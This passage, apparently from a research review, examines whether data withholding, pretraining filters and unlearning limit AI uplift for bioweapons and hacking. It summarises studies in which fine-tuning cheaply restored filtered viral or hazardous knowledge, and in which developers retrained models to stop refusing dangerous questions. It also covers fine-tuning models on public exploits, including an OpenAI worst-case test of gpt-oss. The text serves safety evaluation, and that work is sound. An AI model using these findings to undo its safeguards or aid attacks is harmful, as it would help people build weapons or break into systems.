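Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial, about twice the upper end of this interval, with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

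In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, treats the main result as some assurance that AI had no large effect. That is right if the effect is measured in percentage points. The planners had expected AI to raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference is 6.9 points. The result is less reassuring about the ratio of the two completion rates. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled a small chance of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

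The trial tested beginners using mid-2025 models, so it provides little evidence about experts or newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. The trial may also have made the work look easier than it would be for someone starting alone, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

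### Were hands really the problem?

The obvious explanation for the result is that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up by practice and can't easily write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that published protocols have existed for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately takes a feel for the material, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. The trial offers some support for this explanation, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This may be because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

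The models' advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis recorded that 56 people had requested the correct materials and that only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But only 29 people used both the right pieces of DNA and the right method in their final attempt, and measured against those 29, the success rate is 41%. The 21% rate seems to overstate how much poor manual skill contributed to the failures, because many of the 56 had requested extra pieces of DNA along with the correct ones and then used the wrong pieces.

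Choosing the pieces is purely computational, so better models should help with it. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The 41% may overstate the participants' manual skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, bad advice caused at least some of the failures that seemed to come from a lack of manual skill.

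In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn against relying on inexperience for security, because they think the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Olvera disagrees with Jia and colleagues about whether a beginner could succeed once, but replacing a withheld dataset could take thousands of reliable measurements. Someone who gets an experiment to work after weeks of failure has only one result. Skilled labour therefore limits data production even if Jia and colleagues are right about beginners.

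### Where the contrast weakens

Much biological data is already public. GenBank, the US archive of genetic sequences, opened in 1982, and journals generally require researchers to deposit their sequences in a public archive. Attempts to withhold results have a poor record. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two research teams leave key details out of papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012, after the teams revised the papers, and both appeared in full that year.

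Good, well-organised datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a report by the US National Academies. Functional data, which record what a sequence does in a living thing, are often the scarcest. Bloomfield and colleagues expect these data to matter most for dangerous abilities, because they think the noise and complexity of cells and organisms make effects such as virulence hard to predict from a genome alone.

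Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge evidence against this view, citing several models that predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce. The 16 working viruses from Stanford and the Arc Institute came from models trained on large collections of DNA, including thousands of relatives of one well-known virus. The new viruses were close relatives of natural ones, which suggests that sequences are enough for variations on a familiar design but leaves open whether they are enough for more ambitious changes. Public sequences can also undo some protections. Princeton CITP found that fine-tuning on related viruses quickly restored a filtered model's ability to predict viral genomes.

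Some cyber targets are hard to copy. An industrial controller is a small computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves. Its firmware, the software built into the device, is often proprietary and may stall on an ordinary computer because it needs signals from hardware that isn't there. Somebody can buy more controllers, perhaps second-hand, but each one costs money, resets slowly and may break.

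The machinery around the controller is even harder to obtain. A script can detect that a controller has crashed, but finding out whether a false command would damage a pump requires the pump or a very good simulation of it. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, seems to have needed this kind of test. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges of the same type. Good data on attacks against physical equipment may be as expensive as good data in biology.

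But intruders can do a lot of harm without touching physical equipment. Ordinary servers, office computers and open-source programs are easy to copy, and a model that learns about memory errors from them would probably recognise similar errors in firmware. The cost of copying expensive equipment protects that equipment more than it protects other systems.

### Proposals for tiered access

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, took the case for controlling new biological data to the journal *Science*, and mention an appeal that more than 100 researchers had endorsed. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield and colleagues attach stricter controls to each tier above the unrestricted one:

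- General sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms would require managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloading.
- Data on how animal viruses cross between species would also require an accredited identity.
- Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity would require approval for each use.
- Data on variants that are more dangerous than their natural versions would require screening in advance.

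The two strictest tiers would use trusted research environments. Approved researchers would send their code to these secure computer systems instead of downloading the data, and only checked results could leave. The operators would also withhold the parameters of models trained on very hazardous data, so that nobody could release them as open-weight models.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write binding rules for both private companies and laboratories with government grants. Researchers would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, because Bloomfield and colleagues think existing committees for genetic data can be slow and arbitrary. They admit secure systems with enough computing power for AI would be expensive, and they want Congress to pay for a shared platform.

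*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a practical objection, since scientists had to share data about a new virus quickly in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That seems necessary, but nobody can recall the data afterward, and these pathogens are among those that most need the controls.

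Another proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), would restrict the riskier tools rather than the data. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes a single tiered system for the US government's biological data, to replace agreements that differ between agencies. Most such schemes need a way to tell legitimate scientists from impostors, but *BioTIER* (2026) notes that nobody has yet systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity.

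Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. If one of those countries stays out, its laboratories can repeat the restricted experiments and publish the results. Repeating them would still take money, staff and time, so even an incomplete agreement could delay publication somewhat.

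## Experiments that keep knowledge out of a model

Biology has the best tests of whether withholding data from a model also keeps it from gaining the related ability. There is less evidence in cybersecurity, and most of it comes from quizzes.

### Training a language model without the dangerous documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce a language model that had ordinary knowledge of biology but none that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used the WMDP benchmark as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, both to choose what to remove and to test the result.

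The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched the training data for key terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from WMDP's 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A classifier, which is a small model trained to sort text into categories, then checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. This second stage was meant to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged, such as a hospital's page on hand-washing that mentions pathogens twice. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

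O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. The strongest filter dropped every document with two or more blocked terms, without using the classifier, and removed 8.42% of the main training data. Another version used the classifier only in the last phase of training, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9% to about 5%. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount.

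The WMDP biology quiz offers four answers to each question, so random guessing should score 25%. But always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and requires the model to rate each answer without seeing the others.

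The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the original quiz. On the version with separately rated answers, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the 868 questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended. But scores were lower still with circuit breaking, a treatment applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The filtered models did not do noticeably worse on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

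In the more important test, O'Brien and colleagues checked whether an attacker could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP biology documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' quiz scores. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the model and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

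*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps would still cost only about $50 in computing, provided the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

### The limits of ignorance

A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract, as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

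O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the dangerous passage with a search tool, so can its user, and the model then adds little. This is reassuring when the danger lies in a fact that somebody can look up, but less so for software, where the text in front of the model may be the program under attack. Anyone can read Mantel's source code, but it is hard to notice that a length check is missing, and a model that can notice this is very useful to an attacker.

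A higher quiz score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has regained dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also mixed false information about biological threats into the training data, expecting it to make the models worse. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that text that sounded biological helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

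Filtering training data may keep knowledge out of larger models more effectively than smaller ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. Filtering worked better as model size increased, and in their largest models it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. Those models had under two billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

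### Why halving the data did little

OpenAI used a milder version of the same idea on its open model gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology datasets it had not cut. The two scored about the same on general tests of science and mathematics. Wallace and colleagues retrained o4-mini to stop refusing dangerous questions and expected it to beat gpt-oss on biology, but gpt-oss's biology results were "not off trend".

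This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because the two interventions were very different. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, while OpenAI removed documents at random and kept half. If ten documents mention a fact and each has an even chance of being kept, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024. Random halving therefore erases mostly facts that appear in only one or two documents, and a model can learn the others from what is left.

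The comparison is also less controlled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, and some other difference between them could have hidden a small loss in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gain in safety, and that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology data either. That seems right for data similar to what OpenAI left out, since gpt-oss did well without it. The result is weaker evidence about kinds of data that neither model had seen.

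Experiments on protein models support the idea that a filter's completeness matters more than the volume of data it removes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares several filters on models with 650 million parameters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the training set. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 42 times as many entries. It raised the models' error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest filter.

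### Putting viral knowledge back

The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how easily someone could undo this. They fine-tuned a version with seven billion parameters on all but one species in a genus, a group of closely related species, and then tested it on the remaining species. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted that species' genetic sequence about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training.

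Knowledge carried over less easily to more distant relatives. Wei and colleagues repeated the test with a whole genus held back. In one family of viruses, 1,000 training steps reduced the model's uncertainty about the missing genus by about 20%, but the model still did worse on that genus than on harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker would therefore need data on fairly close relatives of the virus in question.

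Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 could rank mutations by their effect on a virus, comparing its ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Evo 2's correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, which took about 29 hours on one chip. That was close to the result for a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The researchers got almost the same result without any fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to Evo 2's internal values. The model had evidently learned something about these viruses from the data its developers had kept.

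But the fine-tuned model only matched a model that was also bad at the task, and Wei and colleagues say their findings do not show a real-world threat. They also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* makes that comparison for proteins, using models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew. Filtered models of the same sizes improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80, even for the largest model.

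The two sets of results differ less than the papers' conclusions suggest. O'Brien and colleagues call their filtered models resistant because earlier safeguards failed much sooner. The protein paper calls filtering "not durable" because an attacker could easily afford $80. Fine-tuning a filtered language model for 10,000 steps costs about as much. In both cases, the attacker also needs the missing data.

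The type of knowledge probably matters as well. A language model can't work out what happened in a particular experiment from general principles, so it has to read about it. But biological sequences share patterns across species, and a model can learn some of them from data the filter allows. After the researchers fine-tuned a filtered protein model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it recovered about a third of its lost ability to predict viral mutations on a separate set of tests. *ViroBench* (2026) describes a DNA model that classified viruses competitively although its training data contained no viral sequences. According to the paper, the model learned what viruses look like from remnants of old viral infections in the genomes of other organisms.

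### Unlearning cyber knowledge

The best-known experiment of this kind in cybersecurity removed knowledge after training instead of filtering the data. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of questions and used them to test an unlearning method. The cyber questions cover four stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and building an exploit, delivering the exploit, and keeping control afterwards. They gave most attention to the second stage, which they consider the hardest. Unlearning does not affect exploits already packaged in tools such as Metasploit.

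Their method, called CUT, works on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, known as activations. Li and colleagues gave the model a prompt calling it a novice at some subject, such as penetration testing, and another calling it an expert. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction that stands for not knowing the subject. They then retrained the model to minimise

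L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term penalises the model unless text about hacking moves its activations in the novice direction. The second term, weighted by α, penalises any change in its activations on ordinary text. Li and colleagues collected passages about hacking from GitHub and took the ordinary text from Wikipedia.

The researchers tried this method on two open-weight models, removing biological and cyber knowledge together. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score about 25%. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

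| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The method seems to have worked in both fields, but there was much less cyber knowledge to remove. Zephyr-7B started about 40 points above guessing in biology and only 18 points above guessing in cyber. We can't infer from an 18-point drop in a model with little hacking knowledge how the method would work on a model that is good at hacking.

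The small losses on MMLU are also misleading. If one of its 57 subjects fell by 40 points and the others stayed the same, the average would drop by only 0.7 points. Li and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of computer security, including introductory material that a network administrator would need. It also kept its knowledge of college biology but lost introductory virology.

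Some of this damage may come from the text used to preserve the model's other knowledge. Li and colleagues had also collected ordinary computing and biology texts for this purpose, but CUT worked better with Wikipedia. They wanted text very different from the material they were removing, so that the model would not relearn that material. If ordinary computing text can undermine the unlearning of hacking, the two subjects are hard to separate, at least with this method.

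Li and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge. Simple formulas fitted to the activations recovered almost nothing, and an automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer produced only gibberish after more than seven hours. But that search covered one question from each field. Li and colleagues also had closed models in mind, where outsiders can't freely fine-tune the protection away.

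Later work has improved the scores without changing the test much. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), CUT is also known as RMU, and WMDP now has 3,668 questions, down from the 4,157 that Li and colleagues reported. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowers cyber scores further than RMU on two small models while keeping slightly more general knowledge. It still uses Wikipedia as the text to preserve and multiple-choice answers to measure success.

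### Can a model forget hacking and still program?

People who doubt that filtering can work for cybersecurity usually argue that attacking software and writing it take the same knowledge. Mantel shows why this is plausible. To find the long-caption flaw, Ana has to know how a program sets aside memory for text, follow the caption through the code, and understand what happens when the frame freezes. The programmer who fixes the flaw has to do all of that too. Only the later work of turning the freeze into control of the frame is mainly useful to attackers, and people who design protections against it study it too.

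A filter would have trouble separating hacking material from ordinary programming text. "Pathogen" is a rare word outside biology and medicine, but programmers use the vocabulary of hacking every day. "Dependency injection" is a common way of organising code, and a "payload" can be the contents of any message. A list of blocked words would flag a lot of harmless programming text, and a classifier would then have to decide what to remove. A strict classifier would remove lessons on debugging, while a lenient one would keep millions of bug fixes, which show a model what flaws look like. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their documents without serious harm to the model, but they only tried this with biology.

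The evidence so far supports only part of the argument. Li and colleagues' results show that unlearning attack knowledge damages knowledge of defence, and they warn that it may harm defenders as much as attackers. But college computer science knowledge survived the unlearning, which counts against the stronger claim that hacking knowledge can't be removed from a model without removing knowledge of computing in general. Virology knowledge was lost along with weapons knowledge, which suggests that biology has a similar problem, so the WMDP scores alone do not show that cyber knowledge is harder to separate out.

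None of these scores measures whether the model can still debug a program or write a working exploit. A model that can no longer name any attack tool could still detect that Mantel never checks the length of a caption. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. This is easier to believe for biology, where they also tested their models on 122 unpublished questions about especially sensitive material and got similar results, than for cybersecurity, where they had no such questions.

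Li and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models could avoid the damage to defenders by offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals. This doesn't help with open-weight models.

### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic tried to weaken the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model released in 2026, during training. In the release announcement, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to reduce them more than the model's other abilities. The announcement doesn't include the method or any measure of its effect. Anthropic also said that Opus 4.7 is less capable in cyber than Claude Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview is more capable in general, so that gap could exist without any special training.

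Opus 4.6, the previous model in the series, is a more useful comparison. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is notably better at advanced software engineering. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's safety report, puts the two models' cyber ability at about the same level. If programming improved and hacking did not, Anthropic's efforts may have had some effect, but the two skills may also have improved at different rates for other reasons. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without those efforts.

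Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill in training, and it also released the model with safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests. It invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate work. This resembles the two-tier access that Li and colleagues proposed, except that Anthropic also restricts requests.

Results for Claude Opus 5, a later model, suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that in one of Anthropic's internal tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos but exploited far fewer of them. On a version of the Firefox browser, it had almost as many partial successes as Mythos but clearly fewer complete ones. These results are better evidence than a quiz score, but the overall gap was small, and the UK's AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 broadly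 similar to Mythos 5 and only modestly worse.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. On two exploitation benchmarks, Opus 5 did well when given two hours but fell behind Mythos 5 when given six. If Opus 5 were missing an essential fact about exploits, it might have struggled from the start. Falling behind later looks more like trouble with long tasks, which would point to general ability rather than missing data, but this is only a guess from two sets of scores.

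A direct test would apply the design of *Deep Ignorance* to hacking. Researchers would train two models that differ only in their data, with exploits and write-ups removed for one of them, and then have both repair ordinary bugs and attack real programs in a sealed environment. If the filtered model repaired bugs as well as the unfiltered one but failed at the attacks, the argument about overlapping knowledge would be seriously weakened. The experiment would be expensive because the unfiltered model has to be good enough to write working exploits. O'Brien and colleagues could stop training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on a quiz, but a model at that level would probably fail at almost any real exploit, with or without the filter.

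## Experiments that train small models on public exploit data

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on their cleaned-up part of Exploit-DB, and Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss, a larger model, on security competitions. Both teams got smaller gains than one would expect if a specialist's dangerous ability came from data about its domain. In that case, fine-tuning a small model on thousands of published exploits should make it much better at attacking software.

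### Teaching Qwen3-8B from Exploit-DB

Chen and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on over 4,500 examples, one per CVE. Each example began with public information about a flaw, such as its description, NVD metadata and GitHub advisory. A long passage of reasoning then led from the flaw to a one-sentence summary of the attack and a script to carry it out.

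Kimi K2.5, the much larger open-weight model that rewrote the archive's scripts, also wrote this reasoning. The average example contained 5,424 tokens of reasoning and 1,386 tokens of finished answer, so about 80% of the text that Qwen3-8B learned to produce was Kimi's reasoning, and Kimi had also edited the rest. Chen and colleagues say that Kimi wrote better examples when it was given the original exploit than when it wasn't, which suggests that the archive contributed something. But they don't report training a second model on answers Kimi wrote without the exploits, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Exploit-DB and how much from Kimi.

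The training fit on one server with eight high-end chips because the researchers left Qwen3-8B's own parameters unchanged and trained a much smaller set of added ones. They tried many combinations of settings and reported the best run, which may slightly overstate how well the method works.

The model was tested on 68 flaws that were not in the training set. Of these, 46 allowed remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands of their choice on the victim's machine. In Mantel, such a flaw could let a picture make the frame run a stranger's program. The other 22 allowed path traversal, in which an outsider reaches files outside the folder that a program is supposed to share. In Mantel, a stranger could use this kind of flaw to get the frame's saved Wi-Fi password through a request meant for photos.

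GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, compared each resulting exploit with a human-written one from Exploit-DB and gave it a total of up to 26 points across eight criteria. Nobody ran the exploits. On remote code execution, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 6.58 to 9.38. The best of the 17 existing models that Chen and colleagues tested was o3, with 16.96.

The paper's abstract highlights the improvement over the starting score:

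(9.38 − 6.58) / 6.58 ≈ 42.5%

Measured against the distance to o3, the same improvement looks smaller:

(9.38 − 6.58) / (16.96 − 6.58) = 2.80 / 10.38 ≈ 27%

Both figures are correct, but the first is large partly because the model scored so low before training. After training, it earned 36% of the available points, compared with 65% for o3.

### Tidier scripts, but not much better aimed

The scores on individual criteria show where the 2.80 points came from. These are the averages for remote code execution:

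| Criterion | Maximum | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting accuracy | 5 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 2.99 |
| Reproducibility | 5 | 1.04 | 1.76 | 3.31 |
| Safety and side effects | 4 | 1.93 | 2.80 | 3.56 |
| Proof of success | 4 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 2.79 |
| Clarity of logic | 3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 2.28 |
| Guards against unintended use | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Implementation quality | 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
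| Documentation | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

More than half of the gain came from higher scores for safety and reproducibility. A script earns safety points by avoiding destructive commands and unnecessary side effects, which may not matter to an intruder. It earns reproducibility points partly for including instructions and handling errors properly.

Targeting accuracy is the criterion most closely tied to whether an attack would work. It covers whether the script aims at the right component, sends the right kind of request and carries a payload suited to the flaw. The model gained only 0.26 points out of 5 on this criterion, closing about 12% of the gap to o3. A script that sent long text to every part of Mantel except the caption could be safe, well documented and easy to run, but the attack would fail.

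The gains are harder to interpret because a draft that contains no real exploit gets zero on everything except proof of success. A model that simply finished its scripts more often would therefore gain on almost every criterion, including safety. GPT-5 scored 4.10 points, fewer than the untrained Qwen3-8B, and 2.24 of them were for proof of success, the one criterion the rule exempts. In early tests GPT-5 had refused more than 82% of requests for exploits, so its score probably reflects refusals more than a lack of skill.

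The judge may also be wrong. An exploit with one incorrect parameter can look convincing but fail completely, and a working exploit can lose points for differing from the reference. The two highest scores went to o3 and GPT-5.2, which is also the judge. Those scores may be deserved, or they may reflect a bias towards writing like the judge's own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such judges have biases.

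Training made the model worse on path traversal. Its score fell by about a quarter, from 13.53 to 10.18, and its targeting accuracy dropped from 2.06 to 1.46. Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal often follows simple patterns that a model can memorise, while remote code execution tends to come at the end of a chain of steps and takes more reasoning. They saw the reverse in some badly configured runs, where the model overfitted (learned its training examples too closely) and got better at path traversal but worse at remote code execution.

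That fits their explanation, but others are possible. Only about 5% of the training examples involved path traversal, so the model may have come to favour the methods it saw more often. The test also included only 22 flaws, so chance could explain part of the drop.

The specialist looks weaker when compared with other open models. Qwen3-30B, a larger model in the same family, scored 10.44 on remote code execution without any of this training. Kimi K2.5, the specialist's teacher, scored 14.54, so anyone with the hardware to run it would get better exploits from it than from the specialist. Size alone doesn't explain the scores, since Qwen3-14B got 6.21, slightly less than the untrained 8B model.

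Chen and colleagues wanted a compact model for organisations that can't send sensitive data to an outside company. For those organisations, a modest improvement in a model that runs on their own hardware could be worth having. An attacker with a single ordinary computer might also choose such a model.

### Training gpt-oss on 264 security challenges

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high school and college competitions, plus some without a difficulty rating. The challenges covered areas such as cryptography, websites and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The model worked in a sealed environment with common security tools and tried to recover the string hidden in each challenge. It got credit only for attacks that worked. The researchers kept professional-level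 challenges for the final test.

gpt-oss is not a small model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger version, which the researchers used, 116.8 billion parameters, although only 5.1 billion of them are active for any one token. The experiment is still relevant to narrow models because it estimates how much a skilled and wealthy attacker could add to an open model by training it on one domain.

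The researchers also let gpt-oss browse the web. Because many competition challenges have published solutions, the researchers had o3 list every site that contained a write-up or source code for a challenge, and they blocked those sites. They also blocked pages that contained the hidden string and, in most cases, pages that mentioned the challenge by name. The model could still look up how a tool worked, but not how others had solved the challenge.

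Training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. According to OpenAI, the trained model scored three percentage points below o3. These scores count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds only occasionally can still score well.

The researchers then tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to link several steps together. In one, the model had to move between an online shop's machines by exploiting an unprotected server, a flaw in database queries and leaked passwords. OpenAI considered four of the five ranges easy. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with hints.

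Wallace and colleagues also tried to improve gpt-oss by fine-tuning it on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, both as written and after gpt-oss had rephrased them. In another test, they had gpt-oss propose several next steps at a time and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Chen and colleagues also trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, with better results. Imitation seems to help a model that often can't produce a complete exploit, but it did little for gpt-oss, which could already solve many of the challenges.

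An attacker could also let the model keep trying. The researchers estimated the effect of more attempts with this formula:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once. The exponent α allows for attempts that resemble each other. If p is 0.2 and every attempt is independent, α is 1 and seven attempts are enough to pass 75%. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, it takes 39 attempts. (These values of p and α are invented.)

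Fitting the formula to gpt-oss's results on professional challenges gave an estimate of 367 attempts to reach 75%. Wallace and colleagues call the method naive because it extends a curve well beyond ordinary use. They think a well-funded group could feasibly make that many attempts when searching open-source code on its own machines, but that needing so many would probably deter an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed. For example, someone who owns a copy of Mantel can make 366 failed attempts in private, but the owner of the target frame would probably notice if it kept freezing.

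### Why the same approach did more in biology

Wallace and colleagues describe most of gpt-oss's failures on the security tests as failures of general agentic capability, meaning the ability to carry out a long task with tools, rather than of security skill. The model ran slow commands until it hit a time limit, made mistakes with its tools, gave up and guessed, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. On the ranges, it made too little use of the hints. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in general agentic tasks, so they weren't surprised that training on another 264 challenges changed little.

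Wallace and colleagues' diagnosis is plausible, but the boundary between general and specialised skill isn't always clear. An experienced exploit developer may stick with an approach because something in the program's behaviour looks familiar. A model without that experience would give up, which would look like poor persistence. Wallace and colleagues also don't say how many failures they put in each category.

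Wallace and colleagues saw a larger improvement in their biology experiment. They trained gpt-oss with web browsing on a mixture of public and internal biology questions, together with laboratory protocols into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors. The model improved substantially on several tests, but they attribute most of the gain to browsing and to the model no longer refusing to answer. For example, the released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, but after training it did better than human experts.

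Neither change could help much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the security tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model had access to browsing but didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and it found information that advanced the task only 4% of the time.

The answer to a biology question is often on a web page, and a model that can find the page doesn't need to have learned it. In a security challenge, most of the relevant information is in the program under attack, which the model already has. But the 4% figure does not show that all outside text is useless, because the researchers had blocked the pages most likely to help. If gpt-oss had been allowed to read write-ups of the same challenges, its score would surely have risen, though much of the increase would have come from copying.

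Even in biology, training on domain data had limits. The protocols with deliberate errors were meant to improve the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but the model still did worse than human experts. The earlier comparison with o4-mini also suggested that halving the biology data in gpt-oss's original training had made little difference.

The experiment may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as small and incomplete, with many cryptography challenges and no examples of real zero-days. Their harness was simple, and they did not give the model further general training on large numbers of documents before the reinforcement learning. OpenAI also had an interest in a reassuring result because it wanted to release gpt-oss. However, outside experts, including the evaluation group METR, reviewed the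 method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

Tests like this are becoming an expected part of releasing an open model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. But the results go out of date quickly. The 0% on cyber ranges comes from mid-2025 models, which predate Claude Mythos Preview and other much stronger general models. A stronger model might gain more from the same 264 challenges because it would waste fewer attempts on basic mistakes, or it might gain less because it could already solve them.

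### Models that classify flaws, find them or attack

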